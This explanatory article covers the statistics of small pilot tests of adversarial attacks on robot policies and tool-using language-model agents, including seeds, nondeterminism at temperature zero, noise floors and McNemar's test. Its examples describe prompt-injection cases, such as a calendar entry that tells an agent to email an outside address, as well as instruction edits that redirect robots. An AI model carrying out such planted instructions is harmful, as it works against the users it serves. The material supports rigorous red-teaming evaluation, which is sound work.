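# Small pilot tests of adversarial attacks on AI policies: what one or two seeds can and cannot show

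## What is a pilot test of an attack, and what does a seed change?

In machine learning, a policy is a trained system that maps what it observes to actions. Examples include the controller of a robot arm, a program that plays a video game, and a language model that reads its user's email and operates software tools. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to what the policy observes, or sometimes to the data it learns from, meant to make it act wrongly. Researchers with an idea for an attack usually start with a pilot, a handful of runs under one or two random seeds, to see whether the attack has any effect. In these runs, the policy often chooses its most probable output at every step.

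### A robot and an email assistant

In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) attacked robot policies that take in a camera image and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and return a short sequence of movements. The robot carries out the first few movements, takes a new image, queries the policy again, and repeats the cycle. A rollout is one complete run, from the initial state (where the bowl, the stove and the arm start) to success, failure or a time limit. The attacker may change only a few characters of the instruction, and wants the bowl to end up on a plate. A clean run is a rollout of the same policy on the same task without the attack. Each movement changes the next image, so a slightly different reach at the start can lead to a different grip, a different view and a different outcome.

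AgentDojo, a common test bed for language models with tools, is a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat systems built by researchers at ETH Zurich. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 technical post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes the basic unit of such a test. A user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the attacker plants an instruction in the material the agent has to read. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the planted task. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, used 80 pairings of a user task with a planted task. In one, the user asks who else is coming to an event, and the calendar entry contains an order to email an outside address. Ordinary code then checks the simulated environment to see whether the email was sent.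 In this setting, the rollout runs from the user's request to the agent's last action, and the clean run is the same request with no planted text.

### What the success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. Papers define it quite differently. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of attacks on robot policies, uses three definitions. For attacks that only aim to make the task fail, the rate is one minus the task success rate. For attacks that freeze the arm, it is the share of trials in which the arm never moves. For targeted attacks, it is the share of trials in which the robot performs the sequence of actions the attacker chose.

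Li and colleagues warn that under the one-minus-success rule, a failure may come from the policy's own limits. In their own tests, policies trained with a hidden trigger completed 60% of clean trials on a physical arm, so the rule would have given a 40% attack success rate with no attack present. A real attack that they scored by this rule, on the same arm and base model, reached 42.5%.

Clean runs address this problem, and studies use them in different ways. Puthumanaillam and colleagues drop every case in which the clean run failed or the robot could not do the attacker's task even when directly instructed to. For OpenVLA, an openly available robot model, clean success was 76.5%, and the attack success rate of 91.8% covers only the cases left after these exclusions. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, a benchmark of planted instructions, exclude any wrong behaviour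 that also occurred in an attack-free run. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist planted instructions, reports separate rates for user tasks completed with no attack, user tasks completed despite the attack, and attacker goals achieved.

Effect size is another quantity: how much the attack changes the outcome on average over a stated population of cases. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, define a policy's performance as its expected score over a distribution of environments, which takes in objects, lighting, positions and so on. The same definition works for attacks. Write X for a case from that distribution and Y(X) for its outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Then

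effect size = E[Y_clean(X)] − E[Y_attacked(X)]

where E is the average over the whole population, and the result is usually in percentage points. Attack success rate and effect size can come apart completely. If the attacker wants the bowl on the plate and the attack makes the robot drop it every time, the attack success rate is zero and the effect on the task is as large as it can be. An agent that sends the attacker's email and then finishes its user's job gives the opposite result.

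### What one seed holds still

A seed is a number that initializes a random number generator, so the same program with the same seed makes the same "random" draws in the same order. A test of an attack uses several generators and also has some variation that no seed controls. When researchers write only "we used one seed", readers can't tell which generator they mean.

| Source of variation | What one seed gives | What stays unknown |
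|---|---|---|
| Training of the policy | One set of trained weights | Whether a policy from a second training run has the same weakness |
| The attacker's search | One attack | How good an attack the method usually finds |
| Initial state | One starting arrangement, or one list of them | How the attack fares from other starts |
| Sampling of outputs | One draw of words or movements at each step | How often the same attack works from the same start |
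| Automated judge | One verdict per run | How often the verdict would flip |
| Hardware arithmetic | Nothing, since the seed does not reach it | How far rounding alone can alter a run |

Tool-using agents have another source of variation, the behaviour of outside services, which *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists alongside model sampling and scoring. For the last row, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that coding agents' scores still varied with random sampling switched off.

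Few experiments vary more than one or two of these sources of randomness. Hofer and colleagues varied two separately. For each pairing, they ran the attacker's search four times with different seeds, then tried each resulting attack six times on the agent. The four searches give information about the method, and the six repeats give information about the agent's own variability. Running one attack 24 times would have taken just as many agent runs in the final test, but it would not have shown how much the result depended on luck in the search.

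That luck can have a large effect. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), who study attacks that get chat models to produce forbidden content, repeated their attacks with five seeds. For most set-ups the success rate varied by at most 20 percentage points between seeds, but for one it varied by 50. The set had only ten prompts, so a change in the outcome of one prompt moved the rate by ten points.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues held much more constant. They kept the episode seed, the initial state and the policy's weights the same across clean and attacked runs, and for all nine robot models the final score of a case comes from one rollout. Four of the nine generate their movements by a random process, which the researchers ran with a fixed seed. This design is good for attributing a change in behaviour to the altered instruction, but it can't show how often the same instruction would work on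 the same case with a different seed. The researchers also used only one checkpoint (a saved copy of the trained network) per model, so the results don't show whether a second training run of the same recipe would produce the same weakness.

The judge probably deserves more suspicion than it gets. Monteuuis and colleagues work through a case with ten responses. Seven are plainly harmful and always get that label. Three are borderline, and the judge, itself a language model, labels each of them harmful half the time. One pass can give a success rate of 100% and the next 70%, with the attack and the responses unchanged. (If the three verdicts are independent, each of those extremes turns up one time in eight.)

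Judges can also be consistently biased in one direction, and running more seeds does not correct this. Hofer and colleagues used a language model to score candidate attacks during the search, then checked its verdicts against the simulated environment. Against OpenAI's GPT-5, the judge missed no real successes, but only 29.4% of the successes it reported were real. A pilot that relied on the judge alone would have overstated the number of successful attacks more than threefold.

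### Ever, how often, or better than another attack

People confuse three questions about an attack: whether it ever works, how often it works, and whether it works better than another attack. Evidence that settles one can be nearly useless for another.

To show that an attack can ever work, one attacked run that reaches the goal is nearly enough, provided the clean run does not reach it too. Whether an attack can ever work is the question that matters when an attacker can easily keep trying. CAISI took five planted tasks and tried each attack 25 times on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a model from late 2024). The average success rate was 57% for a single attempt and 80% when an attack counted as successful if at least one of its 25 attempts worked.

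If every attempt is independent and has the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance of succeeding every time is p^k. Bjarnason and colleagues measured both rates on ordinary coding tasks, with no attacker involved. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. If every task had the same 34.4% chance, the formulas would give about 88% and 0.5%. The measured rates are much closer together because some tasks are easy every time and others are nearly hopeless. Attack success also varies between cases, so nobody can calculate the chance of at least one success from the average success rate without knowing how the successes are spread over the cases.

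A claim about how often an attack succeeds needs a defined population and a rule for counting attempts. Gong and colleagues allow three attempts per sample and count a success if any of them works. They say their rates hold for the selected tasks, the attacks generated for those tasks and that number of attempts. One model they tested, Meta-SecAlign-70B, was specially trained to resist planted instructions. On language tasks, the attack success rate against it was 3.2% for a standard set of attacks and 36.7% for attacks that aim at a subtly wrong answer. Either rate would be misleading as a figure for planted instructions in general.

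Comparing two attacks is harder still, because "better" can mean a higher average success rate or success on more targets. Hofer and colleagues ran two versions of the same search against GPT-5. One tailors an attack to each pairing of tasks, and the other produces a reusable attack for many pairings. Their average success rates were almost equal, at 4.5% and 4.7%, but the tailored attacks succeeded at least once on about 14% of pairings, and the reusable ones on 30%. For example, across 100 pairings, an attack that always works on 5 and an attack that works one time in six on 30 both average 5%, so a pilot with one run per pairing could not tell them apart. An attacker who gets one try at a random pairing has no reason to prefer either, while an attacker with unlimited tries would choose the second.

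### Why pilots stay small

Pilot tests are small mostly because a physical robot runs one trial at a time, and somebody usually has to put the objects back and write down what happened. Badithela and colleagues put the typical study at 20 to 40 trials. Puthumanaillam and colleagues ran 15 per task condition on their real arm. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) puts the number of real rollouts needed to report one success rate at about 100, which brings the worst-case margin of error down to ten percentage points either way. An attack study needs clean runs as well as attacked ones, which roughly doubles the number of runs.

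Simulation removes the need for resets but doesn't shorten the rollouts. In the tests by Puthumanaillam and colleagues, the program queries OpenVLA after every movement, and another model, VLA-0, needs eight outputs per movement. Searching for an attack multiplies the number of queries. Each round of scoring requires as many queries as the number of candidate attacks times the number of stored observations times the number of samples per pair. For illustration, 50 candidates, 200 observations and 3 samples per pair would require 30,000 queries before the robot moves.

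Hofer and colleagues report how many hours their attacks took on an H200, a data-centre graphics processor. A search that uses the model's gradients took about 1.5 hours for one attack on one pairing, so four seeds on 80 pairings would take about 480 hours for a single target model. Finding a reusable attack with the same method took about 21.9 hours per run. Their alternative, in which one language model writes and refines attacks on another, was faster, at 0.6 and 2.4 hours respectively, but it requires calls to the attacking model, the judge and the target, and commercial providers charge for those. Repeated runs are expensive even without a search, because providers bill by the token (a word fragment) and the 60,000 runs that Bjarnason and colleagues collected used 25.58 billion tokens, or more than 400,000 per run.

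At these prices, one run per case has become normal. Bjarnason and colleagues report that most researchers run an agent only once per task, and Monteuuis and colleagues report that most attack papers use a single seed. It is sensible to start with a small test when an idea may not work, as long as nobody concludes more from the result than a test of that size can support.

### An invented pilot with ten states

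This example uses made-up numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. A team has one trained robot policy and one attack, found in a single search, whose only goal is to make the task fail. They pick ten of the task's possible initial states at random and run the policy twice from each, once without the attack and once with it. All twenty rollouts use the same seed for sampling the policy's outputs. Code checks the objects' final positions, so the test doesn't use an automated judge.

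| | Succeeds under attack | Fails under attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in the clean run | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Fails in the clean run | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The policy succeeds on 9 of the 10 states without the attack and on 4 with it. Five states go from success to failure, and none goes the other way. The observed drop is 50 percentage points, from 90% to 40%. The attack success rate is 60% if every failure under attack counts, and 56% (5 of 9) if the team leaves out the state on which the policy fails anyway. All of these figures come from one checkpoint, one attack and one seed for the policy's outputs. Apart from the presence of the attack, the team deliberately varied only the initial state.

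## How repeatable is a policy when decoding is nearly deterministic?

In the invented pilot, five of ten states went from success to failure when the attack was present. Anyone who attributes all five failures to the attack assumes that a second clean run from each of those states would also have succeeded. Researchers try to make that assumption hold by having the policy choose its most probable output at every step. This removes much of the randomness from a rollout, but often not all of it.

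### Greedy decoding

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature. In ordinary use, the software draws the next token at random with these probabilities. Lowering T moves probability towards the token with the highest score, and at temperature 0 the software takes that token, which is called greedy decoding. Some robot policies choose tokens the same way, using tokens that stand for small movements. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), a study of such action tokens, reports its main results for greedy decoding. On LIBERO, one of its sets of simulated robot tasks, it runs each task from 50 fixed initial states.

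With greedy decoding and exact arithmetic, the same weights and input would always give the same token, and in a deterministic simulator the whole rollout would repeat. But computers round numbers, and the rounding can differ from run to run.

Greedy decoding can also change how well the policy performs. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at 0, using the same scaffold (the program that connects a model to its tools). Another model, Devstral-2, did about equally well at both of its settings. A pilot that attacks DeepSWE-preview with greedy decoding is therefore attacking a much weaker agent than the one people would use, and the result may not apply to the stronger one.

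### How rounding can change an action

A computer stores most numbers with a fixed count of significant digits, so it may have to round the result of an addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example with three digits, in which 1230 plus 23.4 is stored as 1250 instead of 1253.4. The rounding error in each addition depends on the running total, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result.

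Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used to run large models, and get a total that depends on the order. The next number above 1 that BF16 can hold is about 1.0078. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.0043, which is just over half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 1 comes first or second, each small number is less than half the gap, so the total rounds back to 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same answer.

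A model computes each token's score from a very large number of such sums. In this invented example, a robot policy chooses between two actions, each scored by adding three numbers, and the computer keeps three significant digits after every addition.

| Candidate action | Exact score | Large number first | Small numbers first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the gripper: 10.0 + 0.04 + 0.04 | 10.08 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
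| Lower the arm: 10.1 − 0.04 − 0.04 | 10.02 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Greedy choice | Close | Lower | Close |

The robot acts differently even though the weights, the image and the instruction are the same. This can happen only when the two scores are nearly tied. A difference of 0.06 corresponds to probabilities of about 51.5% and 48.5%. If the exact score for lowering the arm had been 9, the gripper would have closed under either order.

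Yuan and colleagues give a real example of a near-tie. Two greedy answers to the same question diverged where the candidates for the next word were "know" and "have". In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities while running the same prompts 50 times, alongside other prompts that varied, on four kinds of processor. Probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly moved, while those between about 0.2 and 0.8 moved noticeably. The underlying scores varied by similar amounts everywhere, but a small change in score has little effect on the probabilities when one token is far ahead. Fu and colleagues suggest that a single run with recorded probabilities may be enough to estimate how exposed a model is to this variation. This would be an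 easy check to add to an attack pilot, since it only requires saving the top two probabilities at each step.

For most tokens, the top two candidates are not nearly tied, but a rollout contains many tokens. If rounding changed one token in 1,000 on average (a made-up rate), a 1,000-token rollout would have about a 63% chance of at least one change.

### Why the order of the sums changes

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to variable scheduling of the many parallel threads on a graphics processor. Thinking Machines quotes this explanation and disputes it. Its engineers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got bit-for-bit identical results every time. They argue that the computation in a language model almost never depends on which thread finishes first.

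Their own explanation is batch size. A server handles several requests at once, and how the software divides up the sums depends on the size of the batch, so other people's requests can affect the rounding in a given request. The experiments by Yuan and colleagues fit this explanation at least as well as the one Yuan and colleagues give, because the experiments varied the batch size, the number of processors and the processor type, all of which can change how the sums are divided.

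Thinking Machines also tested the explanation in an experiment summarized in tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026). The engineers sent the same request to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions, which first diverged at around token 103. After they rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of the sums, all 1,000 completions were identical.

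A team that runs the model itself can therefore get exact repeats, but the model will run more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a performance overhead of about 34% for SGLang's deterministic mode. Yuan and colleagues found that computing in FP32 throughout removes nearly all the variation, but this doubles memory use and running time. A team that calls a commercial model over the internet usually can't use either method, because it doesn't control the software or the other traffic.

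### What one changed action does to a rollout

A policy works in a closed loop, so a flipped action changes the images it receives next, whereas a flipped label in a fixed set of photographs leaves the other photographs unchanged. If the near-tie from the invented example comes at step 12, the gripper closes in one run and the arm moves lower in the other. From step 13 the two runs have different images, so the policy can choose different actions even if rounding never causes another flip.

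Bjarnason and colleagues traced how two runs of a coding agent diverged at temperature 0 on the same task, a change to the Django web framework. The runs matched for 93 tokens. At token 94, one continued with a plan to search for a particular class and the other with a plan to check the source code. In the first run, the agent then searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

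Greedy decoding delays the point at which two runs diverge. For DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first difference between two runs was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. These runs are much longer than 56 tokens, so the delay does little to make the outcome repeatable.

Many differences between repeated runs don't change the outcome. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of when chat models refuse encoded requests, repeated greedy runs on fixed prompts four to eight times per model. Only 12% to 58% of responses were identical, but whether the model refused changed in just 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. A robot can also recover, since a slightly wrong reach shows up in the next image and the policy may correct it. A pilot's results depend on how often the outcome changes, which can't be inferred from how often the text or movements change.

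### How much scores vary at temperature 0

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 settings, combining two processor types, two processor counts and three batch sizes. Their most striking result was for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. The standard deviation of its accuracy on a mathematics competition across the 12 settings was 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32.

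This is the largest figure in their main comparison. The competition has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points, even though more than 90% of its answers diverged somewhere. The standard deviation for the other models and tests in that comparison ranged from about 0.8 to 4.6 points. The researchers varied the hardware on purpose, so a team that stays on one machine with one batch size should get less variation.

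Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of 12 configurations ten times on 500 coding tasks, for 60,000 runs in total. The configurations combined three models, two scaffolds and two temperatures (0 and the suggested setting). Within each configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. At temperature 0, the standard deviation was 1.0 to 1.8 points, and for all six pairings of model and scaffold it was at least as high as at the suggested temperature.

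A standard deviation of 1.5 points sounds small, but it is an average over 500 tasks, and changes in opposite directions largely cancel. Write p_i for the chance that the agent solves task i. If tasks within a run do not affect each other, the variance of the score is the average of p_i(1 − p_i) divided by the number of tasks N. Two runs disagree on task i with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i). The average share of tasks on which two runs disagree is therefore

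2 × N × SD² = 2 × 500 × 0.015² ≈ 0.22

More than a fifth of the tasks would end differently in a second, unchanged run. The standard deviations observed at temperature 0 give shares from 10% to 32%, though each standard deviation is a rough estimate from ten runs. Gains and losses can cancel out in the overall success rate, but not in a pilot's case-by-case count of changes. With an agent like this one, a team that repeated ten runs without any attack should expect about two outcomes to change.

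*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) tested one commercial model, GPT-4.1 Nano, at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7, using three procedures that call the model repeatedly to solve a problem, on three kinds of task. Scores varied between runs about as much at 0 as at 0.7, and in several cases more. Two of the nine combinations of procedure and task were uninformative because every run scored either full marks or nothing. The variation at temperature 0 may come partly from the provider's batching and partly from random choices that the procedures make themselves, which the temperature setting doesn't affect.

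Temperature matters more for short answers than for long chains of calls. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether chat models refused harmful requests under five seeds, and found an average flip rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at 1.0. Length is the most likely reason for the difference, though this would need a direct test. A refusal usually takes one short reply, while a long chain of calls gives a small difference many chances to grow.

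### Policies that are random by design

Some robot policies generate movements from random noise instead of choosing tokens, so they have no most probable token to take. π0, for example, refines the noise step by step into a short sequence of movements. *SentryVLA* (2026), a method for choosing among such sequences, relies on different noise producing different movements for the same image. This variation is part of how these policies work, so better arithmetic does not remove it.

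A team can still make them repeatable. As *Retriever* (2026), a paper on software for robot systems, explains, any policy of this kind can be written as

a = f(z, ε)

where a is the action, z is the policy's input, ε is the noise and f is a fixed function. Whoever records the noise, or the seed that produced it, can replay the run. Outputs from a commercial model over the internet are different, because no seed reproduces them reliably, and the team has to save the outputs themselves.

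Here, a second run with the same noise seed replays one of the many draws the policy could make, so ten identical replays give no information about the other draws. This differs from greedy decoding in a token-based policy, where a second run is another run of the policy as the team has defined it.

Fixing the initial states does not remove the variation either. *What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?* (2026) reports results for two robot policies on the same 1,000 five-task sequences, with the same initial states, under three evaluation seeds. The policies completed all five tasks in 58.8% and 71.6% of sequences, with standard deviations of 1.7 and 1.8 points across seeds. If every sequence had the same chance of success and all outcomes were independent, the standard deviations would be about 1.6 and 1.4 points. A standard deviation estimated from three seeds is very rough, but the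 comparison gives no sign that fixing the initial states reduced the variation.

### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is how often the outcome changes when a team repeats the same clean run with nothing altered. Measuring it takes no special equipment:

1. Choose initial states in the same way as for the attack test, and keep the checkpoint, seeds, software, number format and hardware that the attack test will use.
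2. Run the policy without the attack at least twice from each state, and spread the repeats among the attacked runs, so that both meet the same server traffic.
3. Score every run with the same check as in the attack test, and leave any automated judge switched on, since its mistakes are part of the noise.
4. Count the pairs of repeats that end differently and divide by the number of pairs.

For a policy that generates actions from noise, the team needs two sets of repeats. Repeats with the same seed measure variation from rounding and the environment, and repeats with new seeds measure the policy's own variability. Repeating a few attacked runs is also worthwhile, because an attack may push the policy towards near-ties that it doesn't meet in clean runs. The clean repeats would then understate how much the attacked outcomes vary.

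At the usual 95% confidence level, ten repeats with no change in outcome are compatible with any true rate of change up to 26%. If the outcome changed in 26% of repeats, the chance that ten independent repeats would all agree is 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. This upper limit is higher than the rate worked out above for the coding agents. Lowering it below 5% takes about 60 repeats with no change.

Repeatability also depends on the state, so ten repeats from one easy state can all agree while the policy's choices are nearly random in others. One repeat from each of ten states takes the same number of runs and gives an estimate for the whole set.

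### How to spend a small budget

If repeats nearly always agree, another rollout from the same state adds almost nothing, and the money is better spent on a new state. The gain is easy to calculate. Suppose a team wants the average success rate over a large population of states, and runs the policy m times from each of n states. Then

variance of the estimate = V_between / n + V_within / (n × m)

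V_between measures how much the chance of success varies between states, and V_within, the average of p_i(1 − p_i), measures how much repeats from the same state vary. Adding repeats shrinks only the second term, but adding states shrinks both. For a fixed total of n × m runs, one run per state always gives the smallest variance. The table gives the standard error (the typical size of the error) for 100 runs when the average success rate is 50%.

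| How the team spends 100 runs | Repeats always agree | Repeats disagree 22% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 states, 1 run each | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 50 states, 2 runs each | 7.1 points | 6.2 points |
| 10 states, 10 runs each | 15.8 points | 12.2 points |

In the last row, with a perfectly repeatable policy, 90 of the 100 runs only repeat earlier results. Even with a policy as variable as the coding agents, ten runs from each of ten states give more than twice the error of single runs from 100 states. The same reasoning applies to the difference between clean and attacked runs.

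*Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026), a study of how robot policies cope with changes in lighting, camera position and other conditions, follows this plan. It uses one clean rollout from each of 2,000 initial states per checkpoint, and pairs each altered run with the clean run that started from the same state.

By contrast, Bjarnason and colleagues recommend several runs per task. They calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent over the full set of 500 tasks. This advice is sound for their purpose because they compare agents on a fixed list of tasks, so V_between does not contribute to the error and only repeat runs can reduce it. The same applies to an attack study that makes claims only about a fixed list. Most attack papers, however, are meant to support conclusions about untested states, which requires sampling more states.

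Potatmitis and colleagues split up the variance of individual scores in their data. Differences between whole runs account for only about 1% of it, far less than differences between items or between systems. This 1% is not an estimate of the noise floor, because it leaves out any item whose result changes from run to run while the run's average stays the same. Such changes would be part of the unexplained variance, which is about a quarter of the total.

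Repeats do make sense when a new state is expensive to prepare. If preparing a state costs c times as much as running the policy once, the best number of runs per state is about

m = √(c × V_within / V_between)

With the values behind the table's right-hand column, and if preparing a state takes as much work as four runs, this comes to 1.8, so two runs per state is best. For a perfectly repeatable policy, V_within is zero, so one run per state is best however much work preparation takes. On a physical robot, repeating a state usually saves little work, because somebody has to put the objects back before a repeat too.

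Suppose the team in the invented pilot can run twenty more rollouts. If the policy is stable, repeating the whole pilot would mostly reproduce the same table. The team would do better to use ten rollouts to repeat the clean run once from each of the ten states, which would give a first estimate of the noise floor. The other ten could cover one clean and one attacked run from each of five new states.

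## What can a single seed show?

A claim that some kind of input change never affects a policy covers every state and every seed, including the few in a small pilot. One verified case in which the change alters the outcome is therefore enough to refute it. Written out, the claim is

Y_attacked(x) = Y_clean(x) for every case x

and a single x with two different outcomes makes it false. The case doesn't have to be typical. The team may even have picked it out of thousands because it looked promising, which would inflate a success rate but makes no difference to whether a counterexample exists.

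The change has to be the kind the claim covers. Puthumanaillam and colleagues allow only small edits that leave the original command readable and don't mention the attacker's task. If an edit breaks these rules, they count the attack as a failure even when the robot puts the bowl on the plate, because obeying a plain order to use the plate isn't a weakness.

If the policy or its environment is partly random, "never affected" must mean that the chance of success is the same with and without the change. One pair of runs can't refute that, because two runs without the change might also have ended differently from each other.

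### From a changed outcome to a cause

In the invented pilot, five of ten states went from success in the clean run to failure under attack. To blame the attack for even one of these failures, the team has to accept four premises:

1. The clean run and the attacked run differed only in the input change.
2. Another clean run from that state would also have succeeded.
3. The success check gave the right verdict on both runs.
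4. An arbitrary change of the same size would not have caused the failure.

The team needs premise 4 to claim that the design of the attack mattered, but not to claim only that changing the input caused the failure. A team can test all four premises with one seed. Each premise has turned out to be false in some published experiment or could easily be false in a careless one.

### Were the two runs really matched?

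Researchers usually match runs by giving them the same seed and the same episode number. *Verifying Test-State Identity in Paired Evaluation of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Islam, 2026) shows how this can fail when a simulator runs several rollouts in parallel. Islam ran four at a time on a LIBERO task, stopping two after 8 steps and the other two after 40. The next four rollouts should have started from initial states 4, 5, 6 and 7, but they started from 20, 5, 22 and 7, probably because the simulator slots that finished early had moved further down the list of states.

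This fault is especially likely in attack tests, because a successful clean run stops early while a failed attacked run often continues to the time limit. When Islam used separate jobs in which all rollouts had the same length, all 160 pairs matched. Islam used simple scripts instead of trained policies throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how common the fault is in published work. An easy remedy is to save the identity of the initial state with every run and compare the two logs before counting anything. *The Layer Mystery of VLA* (2026) didn't record its evaluation seeds, so nobody can now prove that the methods it compares started from the same random states.

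Some teams start both runs from a saved point partway through a rollout. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames an agent's failure on something earlier in the run should test this by running the alternative. The researcher returns to a saved state, changes only the suspected cause, and lets the agent continue. The method depends on the continuation matching the original run when nothing is changed, so Pakhomov and Nijkamp measured how often it did.

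Pakhomov and Nijkamp used 24 states of a simulated environment in which tool calls fail at random, at a rate of 5% or 20%. They ran a fixed script instead of a language model. Two fresh runs with the same seed diverged in none of the 24 states at either rate. Runs restored from a saved snapshot diverged from the original in 9 states at the 5% rate and 20 states at the 20% rate. The snapshot held the environment's state but not the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, so different tool calls failed after a restart. Saving that position too eliminated every divergence.

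Five copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 states, even where all five differed from the original run. A team that compared the copies only with each other would have missed the fault. Checking only whether each run succeeded would also have missed it, because the script kept retrying failed calls and the final grade never changed.

The 0-in-24 result is a good example of a measured baseline, but it describes the environment, not a language model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent repeated requests with the same seed to a model that another company hosted, and none of four calls gave the same output. On a system they controlled, all 34 calls gave the same output.

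Robot simulators have similar gaps. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Patch Removal* that LIBERO's standard snapshot omits the gripper's internal command, the camera image at the moment of saving, and some details of how the simulator places and draws fixtures. Omitting the fixture details could change the image a great deal, even though the saved physics was identical. After they added the missing parts, replayed runs reproduced the original actions exactly.

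In an ordinary attack test, the attacked and unattacked runs can also get different random numbers at the same step, even with the same seed. If the attacked agent makes one extra tool call, every later call may get a different number. The input change still causes what follows, but any other change that led to an extra call could have had the same result.

### Would the clean run have succeeded again?

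A small amount of noise can easily look like the effect of an attack. The most direct control for chance is a clean repeat (the previous section explains how to measure the noise floor).

Suppose that the attack does nothing, and that 2% of successful clean runs would turn into failures on repetition. The chance that ten pairs include at least one such failure is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

If 2% of pairs change outcome by chance, the probability of seeing at least one change in 100 pairs is 87%. A team that keeps looking for a single changed outcome will eventually find one, whether or not the attack works. But at the same 2% rate, five or more changes in ten pairs would happen less than once in a million pilots.

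The true rate is rarely known that well. Even if ten clean repeats all agree, the noise floor could still be as high as 26%. Two clean runs are interchangeable, so about half of the changes between them would go from success to failure, which is 13% of all pairs. At that rate, five or more such failures in ten pairs would occur by chance about 0.5% of the time. So if the team's ten clean repeats agree, noise is a poor explanation for all five failures together, though it remains a reasonable explanation for any one of them.

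To verify a particular counterexample, the team should return to that state and repeat both runs. For example, four new clean runs might all succeed while four new attacked runs all fail. If the attack made no difference, each of the 70 ways to divide four successes among eight runs would be equally likely, so the chance of all four falling on the clean side would be 1 in 70, or about 1.4%. Repeating runs from one state is the right way to test whether that state is a real counterexample, though it gives a poor estimate of an average over many states. If the policy is perfectly repeatable, the first pair of runs is enough.

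Many policies are far from repeatable. *AgentRewind* (2026) ran tool-using language-model agents three times on each of 82 tasks and scored them with ordinary code. All three verdicts agreed on 48.8% to 90.2% of tasks, depending on the model and the way the agent worked. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) tested trained policies on a physical robot arm with ten fixed object placements. Two tests of the same policy differed by two successes on average, so at least two of the ten placements must have changed outcome on average, and more if some changes cancelled out.

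*SEAR* (2026), a study of self-improving robot agents, compares agents with and without a library and checks every gain against one extra run without the library. On LIBERO tasks that the agents had not yet solved, the extra run did as well as the runs with the library. Without this control, readers would have credited the library with gains that came from trying again.

Noise is most misleading when a team drops every state in which the clean run failed. Suppose a stochastic policy succeeds 90% of the time from every state, and the attack does nothing. The clean run then succeeds in about 90 of 100 states. About nine of the attacked runs from those 90 states fail by chance, so the team counts about nine changes from success to failure. It counts none from failure to success, because it dropped the states where those could have occurred. A team that wants to drop states the policy can't handle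 should use one clean run to choose them and a second clean run to compare with the attack.

### The exact McNemar test

McNemar's test is the standard test for matched pairs with yes-or-no outcomes. It uses only the discordant pairs, in which the two runs end differently. Let b be the number of pairs that go from success to failure under attack, and c the number that go from failure to success. The null hypothesis is that a discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), which compares two ways of running the same robot policies, gives the exact two-sided form:

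p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, i) × (1/2)^(b + c), summed over i from 0 to the smaller of b and c

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of n. If the formula gives more than 1, p is 1. In the invented pilot, b is 5 and c is 0, so p is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. This is the chance of getting all heads or all tails in five tosses of a fair coin. A sixth change in the same direction would lower p to 0.031, below the usual threshold of 0.05.

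| Success to failure | Failure to success | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.0625 |
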